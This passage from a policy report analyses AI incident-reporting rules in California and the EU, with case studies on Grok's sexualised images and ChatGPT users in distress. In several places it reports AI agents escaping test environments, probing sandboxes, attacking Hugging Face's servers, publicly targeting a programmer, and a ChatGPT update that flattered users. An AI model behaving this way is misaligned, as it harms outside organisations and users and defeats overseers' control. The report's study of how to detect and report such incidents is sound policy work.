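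OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

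This wording would cover the Hugging Face breach but omit some similar events. It might not cover an agent that deleted another company's data without reading it, or one that took over OpenAI's own servers. KQED describes another OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. That escape would probably not count either if the model bypassed no security controls at GitHub and revealed nobody else's secrets. The wording is also too broad in another respect, because almost any successful hacking test shows conduct that "could" defeat a third party's security. The rule would need to exclude attacks that stay within the assigned target.

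GovAI's brief goes further. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to identify whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
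7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would change the trigger, but the breach shows why the other five matter too. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident could not have started until someone linked the attack to OpenAI's models. Lowering the harm threshold would not shorten that delay, but better identification of agents would.

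The outside investigation also had limits that a regulator might not have accepted. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, studied the models' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively the company responded.

The White House demand for immediate disclosure is the broadest as written, because it includes no injury requirement or minimum loss. Its reach in practice will depend on how officials define an incident. If they count only events that have already hurt people, a breach like the one at Hugging Face could still go unreported.

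*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It argues that SB 53 should produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, and that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The current trigger falls short of this standard. The law did not require a report of what OpenAI calls the most severe activity of its kind from its models, so it missed some of the evidence it is meant to collect. But the standard does not determine where a new threshold should go.

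California's government has accepted that its law needs to change. In November, the governor announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and let the state order a dangerous model shut down (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement does not specify a new trigger, which the legislature would have to enact. A spokesperson for the governor had earlier defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated".

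### The dispute over near misses

The attack on Hugging Face was a harmful event rather than a near miss, because another company lost control of its servers and private data, but California does not count that kind of harm. The internet access in May is a better example of a near miss. A law could cover the July attack by adding unauthorised access to its list of harms, but it would need a near-miss trigger to cover the warning signs.

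Whether such a trigger would produce too many reports depends heavily on how incidents are counted. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, and Hugging Face recovered around 17,600 separate actions. A rule that groups events by common cause would put all of this in one report. Newsom's announcement refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Even several hundred such reports a year would be far fewer than the crash reports American road-safety officials already handle.

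The objection is stronger against a duty to report attempts. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed network settings over the course of one training run. If developers had to report every failed probe, a single run might produce more reports than a regulator could read. Requiring a report only when the model gets past a restriction would exclude most of these, but it would also miss a rise in attempts before the first success. Developers could report those attempts as periodic totals.

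Critics can also fairly say that "could have caused harm" is too vague for a law that carries fines. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition even of an AI incident as of July 2025, and a cautious lawyer could imagine harm from almost any software error. Aviation reduces this problem by listing reportable events. An AI law could also list events that leave a record, such as a model connecting to a network its developer meant to block, using a credential nobody gave it, or entering a computer outside the test. Such a list would miss new kinds of failure, so it would need regular updates.

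Developers worry that an incident report may reveal a weakness that has not been fixed. The public may never see the report, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. If the breach had been reportable and OpenAI had done only what the law required, people might have learned about it from the state's anonymised summary in January 2027, or might not have recognised it there. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants companies to publish records of what their engineers asked and what their agents did. A law could delay publication until the affected companies had fixed the weakness, but still require the developer to tell the victim immediately.

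The hardest objection is that mandatory reports could discourage honest tests. OpenAI switched off some safety filters to measure its models' full hacking ability. If a candid report leads to an investigation, a company may choose an easier test or look less closely at the results. The aftermath partly supports this fear. California's attorney general opened an investigation, Alabama's sent a subpoena, and 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents.

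However, those consequences followed a voluntary disclosure, so the absence of a duty to disclose did not protect OpenAI. That absence may instead have given other companies a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes only after OpenAI did. A general duty would at least stop a company from gaining an advantage by staying silent.

The legal protection that GovAI wants to test could reduce the remaining deterrent. American aviation regulators waive some penalties for pilots who promptly report an inadvertent violation, but not for accidents. Similarly, an AI law could have protected OpenAI if the company had reported the unauthorised internet access in May, while leaving it liable for the July attack on Hugging Face.

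## The EU AI Act: serious incidents without a headcount

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of victims for an incident report. One death can be enough, and so can discrimination that injures nobody. Two articles of the Act require reports of "serious incidents". Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most capable models.

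### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these results:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
3. an infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment

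The Act required the European Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026, so the interpretations below could still change.

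Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), harm to health is serious if, for example, it threatens life, requires a hospital stay or impairs a body function, even temporarily. A psychological disease also counts if it keeps someone from significant activities such as day-to-day functioning. California's law leaves it unclear whether such a condition is an injury.

A disruption of infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. If an AI system blacks out a city for three days before engineers restore the power, the disruption is serious but probably not irreversible. Any deaths would still count as serious incidents. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include contaminated water, permanently lost patient records and destroyed equipment that nobody can readily replace. A provider that can't yet tell whether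 a disruption qualifies should file an initial report.

Under the draft, property damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. A wrecked €1,000 laptop passes that minimum, while €1.9 million of damage to a €40 million turbine does not. The Commission would also consider whether the damage is permanent and how it affects people's livelihoods, which might exclude the laptop. For environmental damage, the draft gives no figure, only factors such as extent and duration.

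Article 3(49) doesn't require an infringement of rights to be "serious". The Commission nevertheless proposes that providers report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's bill of rights). Otherwise, it argues, authorities would receive reports that need no action. That concern is reasonable, but the proposed test depends on how many people are affected without setting a number, so a provider cannot tell from the draft whether 50, 500 or 5,000 wrongly rejected applicants are enough. A footnote on health similarly suggests that seriousness should generally depend on the scale of the harm, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that refers to a single person.

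### What "indirectly" adds

Under the draft, an AI system is a cause of harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. This applies even when a human decision comes between the system and the harm. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result to choose the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly harmed the patient. The Commission also gives a hiring example in which software rejects qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity and the employer considers only those who passed.

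This is much broader than the crash-reporting order's 30-second window. The Commission would exclude incidents caused by unexpected user errors but include reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider could therefore argue that a customer's error was unforeseeable.

### Deadlines and the clock

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Within these limits, a provider must report immediately once it has established that a causal link between its AI system and the incident exists or is reasonably likely. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It may send an incomplete report first.

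The outer time limit for reporting runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a public authority. Including deployers partly addresses the problem that developers hold the logs but other people see the victims. The European Commission would give deployers 24 hours to inform the provider. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's duties. Neither has to report harm that both have failed to notice.

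The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which the Act defines by the number of countries affected, not the number of people. An unlawful act qualifies if it harms people's collective interests in at least two member states besides those where it originated or where the responsible company is based. It also qualifies if the same operator causes harm with common features in at least three member states at the same time. In the Commission's reading, a widespread infringement must also be a serious incident, so geographical spread shortens the reporting deadline but doesn't create a duty to report.

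After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

### Sectors that report under other laws

Many providers of high-risk systems will have to report much less than the four-part definition suggests. If a system is a medical device, its provider has to report only rights infringements under Article 73, because device law already covers deaths and injuries. The misread scan would therefore often fall outside Article 73, even though the Commission uses it to explain indirect harm.

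The same limit applies to stand-alone high-risk systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties elsewhere. The draft applies it to critical infrastructure and to some credit and insurance systems, since financial firms have their own numeric rules. Article 73 does not cover AI built into cars and aircraft at all.

The draft seems inconsistent on infrastructure. In one passage, a provider that reports a severe disruption under EU cybersecurity law should also treat it as a serious incident under the AI Act if the disruption is irreversible. In another, providers of AI for critical infrastructure need to report only rights violations. If the second passage prevails, the two-day limit for infrastructure will rarely matter. Many providers would have to report only rights violations, a trigger that the Commission wants to restrict to large-scale harm.

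### What applies in December 2026

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education and credit, according to the National Law Review, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The amendment also requires some providers to report directly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, instead of to national authorities.

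It is less clear whether the delay covers incident reporting under Article 73. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a delay to most of the duties in Chapter III, but Article 73 is in a later chapter. A timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists serious-incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026. Both could be right, because Chapter III contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk. If the delay includes those rules, Article 73 is in force but does not yet apply to any system. In practice, a provider of hiring software has little reason to expect enforcement before December 2027.

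The duty for general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

### General-purpose models

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it sets no number of days. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, not models, so the definition does not fit this duty neatly. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details, and providers that don't follow it must show in another way that they comply.

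Commitment 9 of the Code, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days as Article 73. It adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so it would have had until 25 July to report the breach.

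Developers must update their reports at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This makes it harder to leave a low early estimate uncorrected. The final report must include any related patterns, such as data on near misses, although a near miss doesn't trigger a report by itself.

The Code lets a developer include similar incidents in its report on the first one, as long as it meets the first deadline. The number of reports can therefore be far below the number of incidents. The rule does not add up the harm from separate incidents to decide whether a report is due.

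The Commission published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that filing is not an admission of wrongdoing, and that the form has no field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final. The AI Office therefore has to take care not to count the same incident more than once, a familiar problem with follow-up reports on medicines.

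Unreleased models are a larger gap. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Commitment 9 of the Code covers the "entire model lifecycle", but the Code gives the Act's definitions priority, so a developer could argue that a prototype it never releases has no lifecycle in the legal sense. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese news site Huxiu, calls this a structural flaw in a law written for finished products. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An attack carried out entirely by an unreleased prototype would be the hardest case.

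### A hiring system that takes off three points

Suppose a company sells a hiring system to 400 employers, each with 500 applicants a year, or 200,000 in total. Ten per cent of the applicants belong to one ethnic group. The system scores applicants out of 100, and employers interview everyone who scores above 70. Without bias, scores in every group would follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. But a fault takes three points off the score of each member of this group.

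| Applicants from the group | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Share interviewed | 15.9% | 9.7% |
| Interviewed, all employers (of 20,000) | 3,173 | 1,936 |
| Interviewed, average employer (of 50) | 7.9 | 4.8 |

Because of the fault, 1,237 people don't get an interview. Employers reject 18,064 members of the group in total, so the fault causes only about one in fifteen of these rejections, and no applicant can tell whether it caused theirs.

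An average employer can't tell either. If it compares the group's interview rate with that of its other 450 applicants, the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Across all 400 employers, the same gap is about 23 standard errors. Only the provider could easily find the fault, and it would need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive data. The Digital Omnibus allows companies to process such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. Abreu Advogados describes this as an exceptional permission, not a duty to test. A provider that doesn't test may never become aware of the fault, in which case the 15-day reporting period doesn't start.

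It is also unclear when the incident happens. On a plain reading of Article 3(49), it could happen the first time someone loses an interview because of the fault, if that breaks equality law. Under the draft guidance, it happens only once the harm is large-scale. About 3.4 people a day lose interviews because of the fault, so it would take about two weeks to affect 50 people and five months to affect 500.

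In its hiring example, the Commission treats the employer's reliance on the software as part of an indirect cause. That is a good answer if the provider objects that its system excluded nobody, since every applicant received a score and the employers chose the cut-off.

The law has no headcount, but it still matters whether the fault counts as one incident or many. As one incident, it involves 1,237 lost interviews. If each employer's hiring is a separate incident, each involves only about three, and none looks large in scale. The lost interviews all come from a single fault, which is a strong reason to count them as one incident. The Commission's examples also describe discrimination by a system, not by each customer. But neither the Act nor the draft has a grouping rule to settle this.

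The definition of a widespread infringement comes closest, because it links harms that have common features and the same operator. If the employers were spread over three countries, the provider might have two days to report instead of 15. But under the draft, the provider would first have to decide that the incident was serious, and then report it to the authorities in each country where it occurred. Those authorities must immediately notify the Commission, which could add up the totals.

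### Who decides what is serious

Under the EU AI Act, one death is enough to make an incident reportable, so a company gains nothing by keeping deaths at 49 instead of 51 or by dividing them among several incidents, as it might under the American laws. But companies have more room to decide that other harms don't qualify, much as American hospitals do with data breaches.

DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry has criticised the definition for its vague or undefined terms. Vague terms can lead a cautious company to report too much, especially since the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. They can also help a company that would rather not report. The same firm's *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open and gives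 model providers some leeway.

There seem to be no public totals of the reports filed so far, so we can't tell which effect is larger. The known cases are mixed. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but in September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had filed no formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, and that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI's decision may therefore have been a breach of the law or a defensible reading of it.

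The Commission has supplemented incident reports with its own inquiries. In August it confirmed that it had sent information requests to AI providers, more than 30 of them by Huxiu's account. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission later asked the two companies how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The question suggests that the reports it already had did not give it a reliable count, though it may also have wanted to learn about minor incidents.

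Civil-society groups want the Commission to check such answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain were joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. For the hiring system, the equivalent would be an authority that could run its own bias test on the provider's records without waiting for the provider to find the missing three points.

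## Grok images and ChatGPT conversations: harm spread over many people

The fault in the hiring system denied 1,237 people an interview, but no single applicant or employer could have noticed it. The harm in two real cases is hard to count for related reasons. In the winter of 2025–26, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, posted millions of sexualised images on the social network X. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of severe distress each week.

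Grok's images are an example of diffuse harm, which is small or rare for each person (at least by the law's standards) but large across a population. Victims can usually identify the image and the tool that made it. ChatGPT may cause statistical harm, a kind of diffuse harm that is detectable only as a higher rate of cases, so nobody can confidently blame the chatbot for any single case.

### Three million images or one incident

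X users could ask Grok to undress the person in a photo, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. Requests surged after 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. X then limited the feature to paying users and, about a week later, barred requests for images of real people in revealing clothing.

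The best-known figure comes from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who analysed Grok's posts for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The next five websites averaged 79 an hour. Oh's figure is a one-day average, although Gomez and colleagues describe it as the peak, and a later estimate is higher. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used an AI tool to sort a random sample of 20,000 images. It classed 12,995 as sexualised and scaled this up to 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Over eleven days, that averages about 11,400 an hour.

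Most of the disagreement between such estimates comes from definitions. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women and arrived at 1.8 million. The CCDH also included men and children, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Sampling error explains little of the gap, because with a sample of 20,000 it would move the CCDH's total by only about 31,000 either way. As Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, the CCDH did not look at users' requests, so its total mixes altered photos of real people with images that Grok invented from text.

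Sampling error matters more for the rarest and most serious category, sexualised images of children. The CCDH found 101 of these in its sample and estimated 23,000 in total. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000, but with only 101 observed cases the true figure could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000.

Nobody seems to have published the number of victims. The Star describes a student whose photo was altered by two strangers in turn, making two images and two users but one victim. MrDeepfakes, a former website, hosted 43,000 fake sexual videos of 3,800 people, or about eleven per person. At that ratio, three million Grok images would depict about 265,000 people. The ratio could easily be wrong for Grok, whose targets included many ordinary users as well as celebrities, but it shows how much the count depends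 on what the law treats as one incident.

| One incident is | Number of incidents | People harmed in each | More than fifty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image | 3 million | Usually one | No |
| Each victim | 265,000 | One | No |
| Each day | 11 | 24,000 or more on average | Yes |
| The image-editing feature | 1 | 265,000 | Yes |

Sidhu and colleagues list how to count one model's harm across many people or deployments as an open problem. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents in the news, gave the whole Grok episode a single entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). Counting it as one incident is sensible because one feature caused all the images, as long as the report also gives the number of images, people and days. X could probably count the people better than outsiders can, since many requests concerned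 photos that known accounts had posted.

Grouping the images would still not trigger a report under the American frontier AI laws. Their thresholds cover deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so fake nudity does not count toward them, even with 265,000 victims. The EU's definition of a serious incident fits better because it includes infringements of fundamental rights, but Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, which do not normally include image generators.

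Authorities could learn about Grok's images without an incident report because the images were public. Victims could also take action themselves. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the MP Jess Asato sought an order compelling xAI to build permanent safeguards. Private use is much harder to see, and only xAI can count the images made on Grok's own website and app. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January, but that the website and app could still produce more explicit images.

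### From percentages to people

ChatGPT conversations are private too, so the main figures come from the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly users who show each of three signs. It doesn't give the total number of users, but Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that OpenAI's chief executive had claimed 800 million weekly users earlier that month.

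| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, if there are 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would overstate the number of people. Gomez and colleagues apply the 0.07% figure to "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation" together, but OpenAI reports suicidal signs separately, at about twice that share.

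These figures measure distress and don't directly measure harm. A user may have been planning suicide long before opening ChatGPT, and the conversation may have helped that user. Estimating harm would require knowing how the same people would have fared without the chatbot.

Measurements of distress are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that detecting rare conversations requires tolerating some false positives. Suppose 0.07% of users are in crisis, and a classifier finds 80% of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag about 1.25 million people, of whom only 448,000 are in crisis. The company would then report that 0.16% of users are in crisis, more than twice the true share.

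A weekly figure is also a poor guide to the yearly total. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would be 560,000. If they were different people each week, it would be 29 million.

Comparable data from other companies are scarce. As of May 2026, Google had not released an equivalent of OpenAI's suicide figure for its own chatbot, Gemini. Gomez and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe "disempowerment potential", roughly the potential to weaken a user's own judgement, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million by December 2025 and cites an October 2025 survey in which 35% of American adults under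 50 used AI at least weekly for mental health support.

### Eight hundred deaths in eighty thousand

The usual tool for statistical harm is an excess-rate estimate, which subtracts the expected number of cases from the observed number:

excess = observed cases − (baseline rate × people × years).

Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot, and without it 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year. The expected number of deaths without the chatbot is 80,000 a year. If the chatbot raises the rate by 1%, the expected number is 80,800. The 800 additional deaths are sixteen times a threshold of fifty, but the chance that the chatbot caused any particular death is 800 in 80,800, or about 1%.

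Lowering the reporting threshold from fifty deaths to one does not solve this. Even under the EU AI Act, where a suspected link to one death is enough to require a report, a provider could be almost certain that its chatbot had caused hundreds of deaths, yet have no particular reason to suspect it in any one of them. In some cases the provider would have stronger evidence than averages, for instance if a transcript showed the chatbot encouraging a user to die.

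The excess is hard to detect because suicide rates vary by country, age and sex, and nobody is likely to know a chatbot's users well enough to predict their rate within 1%. If the analyst uses a baseline of 10 per 100,000 and the true one is 10.1, the error alone creates 800 apparent excess deaths in a yearly total of 80,000, while a true baseline of 9.9 would hide 800 real ones. More users would not help, because the error grows in proportion to their number. Random variation is a smaller problem, since chance would rarely move the total by more than about 550.

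An excess is also a net figure. If the chatbot caused 2,000 deaths and prevented 1,200, the records would show the same excess of 800. A regulator would want to know about the 2,000, since better safeguards might prevent those deaths without losing the benefit.

A randomised experiment would remove the baseline problem, because both groups would have the same underlying rate. But if the operator gave half its 800 million users a safer version for a year, the expected difference would be 400 deaths. A standard statistical test would detect that difference less than a third of the time, even if the operator learned of every death. Weekly signs of suicidal planning are far more common. A 1% difference in those signs would mean 606,000 people in one group and 600,000 in the other, which the operator could easily detect from a single week's data. The operator would still have to assume that fewer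 signs mean fewer deaths, when users might instead have learned to hide their plans.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues included Grok's images and psychological harm from chatbots in their test of reporting criteria. They drew up eight criteria from AI law and fields such as public health and finance, and applied them in order.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
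| 1. Causation | Was AI a cause? |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude the area, as with military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Do earlier incidents share a root cause, so that they belong together? |
| 5. Harm | Is the harm in a recognised category, and is it at level 4 or 5 of 5? |
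| 6. Spread | Does containment need several countries? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Has a narrow escape revealed a fault that other systems may share? |

An incident can have one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

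| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage by Chinese-linked hackers who used Claude; Grok's images; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian websites that fed propaganda to chatbots |
| Alert | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

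The assessors escalated the Grok and psychological harm cases because Criterion 4 let them treat thousands of images or conversations as one incident. A single image or conversation was too minor to escalate. The criterion is based on the root-cause grouping in the EU's rules for financial firms.

The result for these two incidents is less secure than it looks. Escalation required level 4 harm, but when Gomez and colleagues used the severity scale's numerical descriptions, neither incident got above level 3 in any category. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine ratings across categories. The result seems to rest partly on the assessors' sense that millions of images must be severe. The assessors had also designed the criteria themselves, and a test on ten chosen incidents can't show how many false alarms the criteria would raise in daily use.

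The more useful result is their explanation of why current laws miss incidents. They identify four causes:

1. Most triggers wait for confirmed harm, even when a developer can see the danger but not the victims.
2. Laws assess each incident alone, so small harms never add up.
3. Some legal tests are too vague for a company to apply to its data. Others use exact numbers that exclude moderate harm, such as a breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users.
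4. Laws look for events with a beginning and an end, but some harms are "standing conditions" that continue all the time.

Chatbots cause psychological harm across borders every day. A disclosure trigger that counted this ongoing harm as an incident would always be met and would give the regulator no new information, but if the trigger excluded the harm, companies would not have to disclose it however much worse it became.

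### Tolerances

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose introducing tolerances, or limits on the rise in a harm rate, in three steps. Developers would first adopt common categories of harm, because OpenAI's "psychosis or mania" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" measure different things. They would then monitor those categories continuously. The limits would be set last, and could be triggered by a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a fixed level in a particular category.

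If a regulator took 0.07% of weekly users as the baseline for signs of psychosis or mania and allowed a 10% rise, the company would have to report once the rate passed 0.077%. The weekly number of people showing these signs could therefore rise by 56,000 before a report was due. If chance were the only concern, the tolerance could be much tighter, because random variation in a count of 560,000 is less than 0.3%.

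Changes in measurement are the bigger problem. If OpenAI improved its classifier to find 70% of cases instead of 60%, the measured share would rise by 17% and exceed the tolerance, even though users were no worse off. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with earlier ones for this kind of reason. A regulator could require companies to run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations, which would show how much of any change in the share came from the classifier.

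A tolerance would have worked better for Grok, whose image output rose fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next. But it would be wrong for sexualised images of children, where no baseline is acceptable and a single case should trigger disclosure. Gomez and colleagues also want severity scales to account for who the victim is, including whether they are a child.

### Complaints as evidence

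A company's own monitoring can miss problems that its users notice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage some to stop taking their medication. People complained online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) doubt that social media would catch a less entertaining fault, or one that affected only a small group. They propose permanent channels where anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience. The developer, a client such as a hospital, or an outside body would combine the reports and act on patterns. The researchers knew of no such public system in mainstream use.

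Automated monitoring can miss such harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a government reporting system modelled on those for medicines, transport and cybersecurity. Developers would have to report narrowly defined, severe events, while users and others could voluntarily report lesser ones. Harm spread over many people would therefore be reported only voluntarily, at least until regulators widened the reporting requirement.

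Regulators can search the complaints for disproportionate patterns, as they do with drug reactions. But complaints arrive one at a time, and an analyst who repeats an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually get a false alarm. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) adapted sequential tests, which allow for constant checking, to compare a group's share of complaints with its share of users. If a group makes up 10% of users and the analyst wants an alarm when its share of complaints is more than twice that, the limit is 20%.

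One version works like a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and stakes it on the next complaint coming from the group. In a simplified form, each complaint from the group multiplies the money by 1.8, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends exactly 20% of complaints, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1,

so the gambler can expect no profit and has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching $290. If the group sends half the complaints, the money grows by about 20% with each one and passes $290 after roughly 32. An analyst who tests 29 groups at once and raises the alarm at $290 has at most a 10% chance of any false alarm, however often the analyst looks. The actual test adjusts the stake as complaints arrive.

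An alarm shows that a group files more complaints than expected for its size, but its members may only be more willing to complain. To infer greater harm, the analyst therefore needs an assumption about reporting. If no group files more than 1.25 times as many complaints per harmful event as the average, then a group with 1.75 times its expected share of complaints must have a rate of harm at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 ÷ 1.25).

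Dai and colleagues tested three versions in hindsight on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. All three flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version and the size of the disparity they tested for. They would have done so between 22 February and 20 April 2021. Doctors had already begun to suspect this side effect.

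They also simulated complaints about mortgage refusals at three large American lenders, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. When the betting test looked for groups with more than 1.2 times their expected share of complaints, it needed 403 to 638 complaints on average. In the groups it found, applicants with healthy finances were refused at about 1.65 to 1.7 times the average rate. Another version of the test was less reliable. In a simulation where people with weaker finances complained most, it flagged groups whose true rate was on average only 5% above normal.

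For a chatbot, the groups could be teenagers, speakers of one language or users of a particular model version. The test cannot detect harm that affects everyone equally, because no group stands out. If the flattery in ChatGPT's April update had affected all users equally, comparing age groups would not have revealed it, but comparing those users with users of the previous version might have.

### More use or more harm

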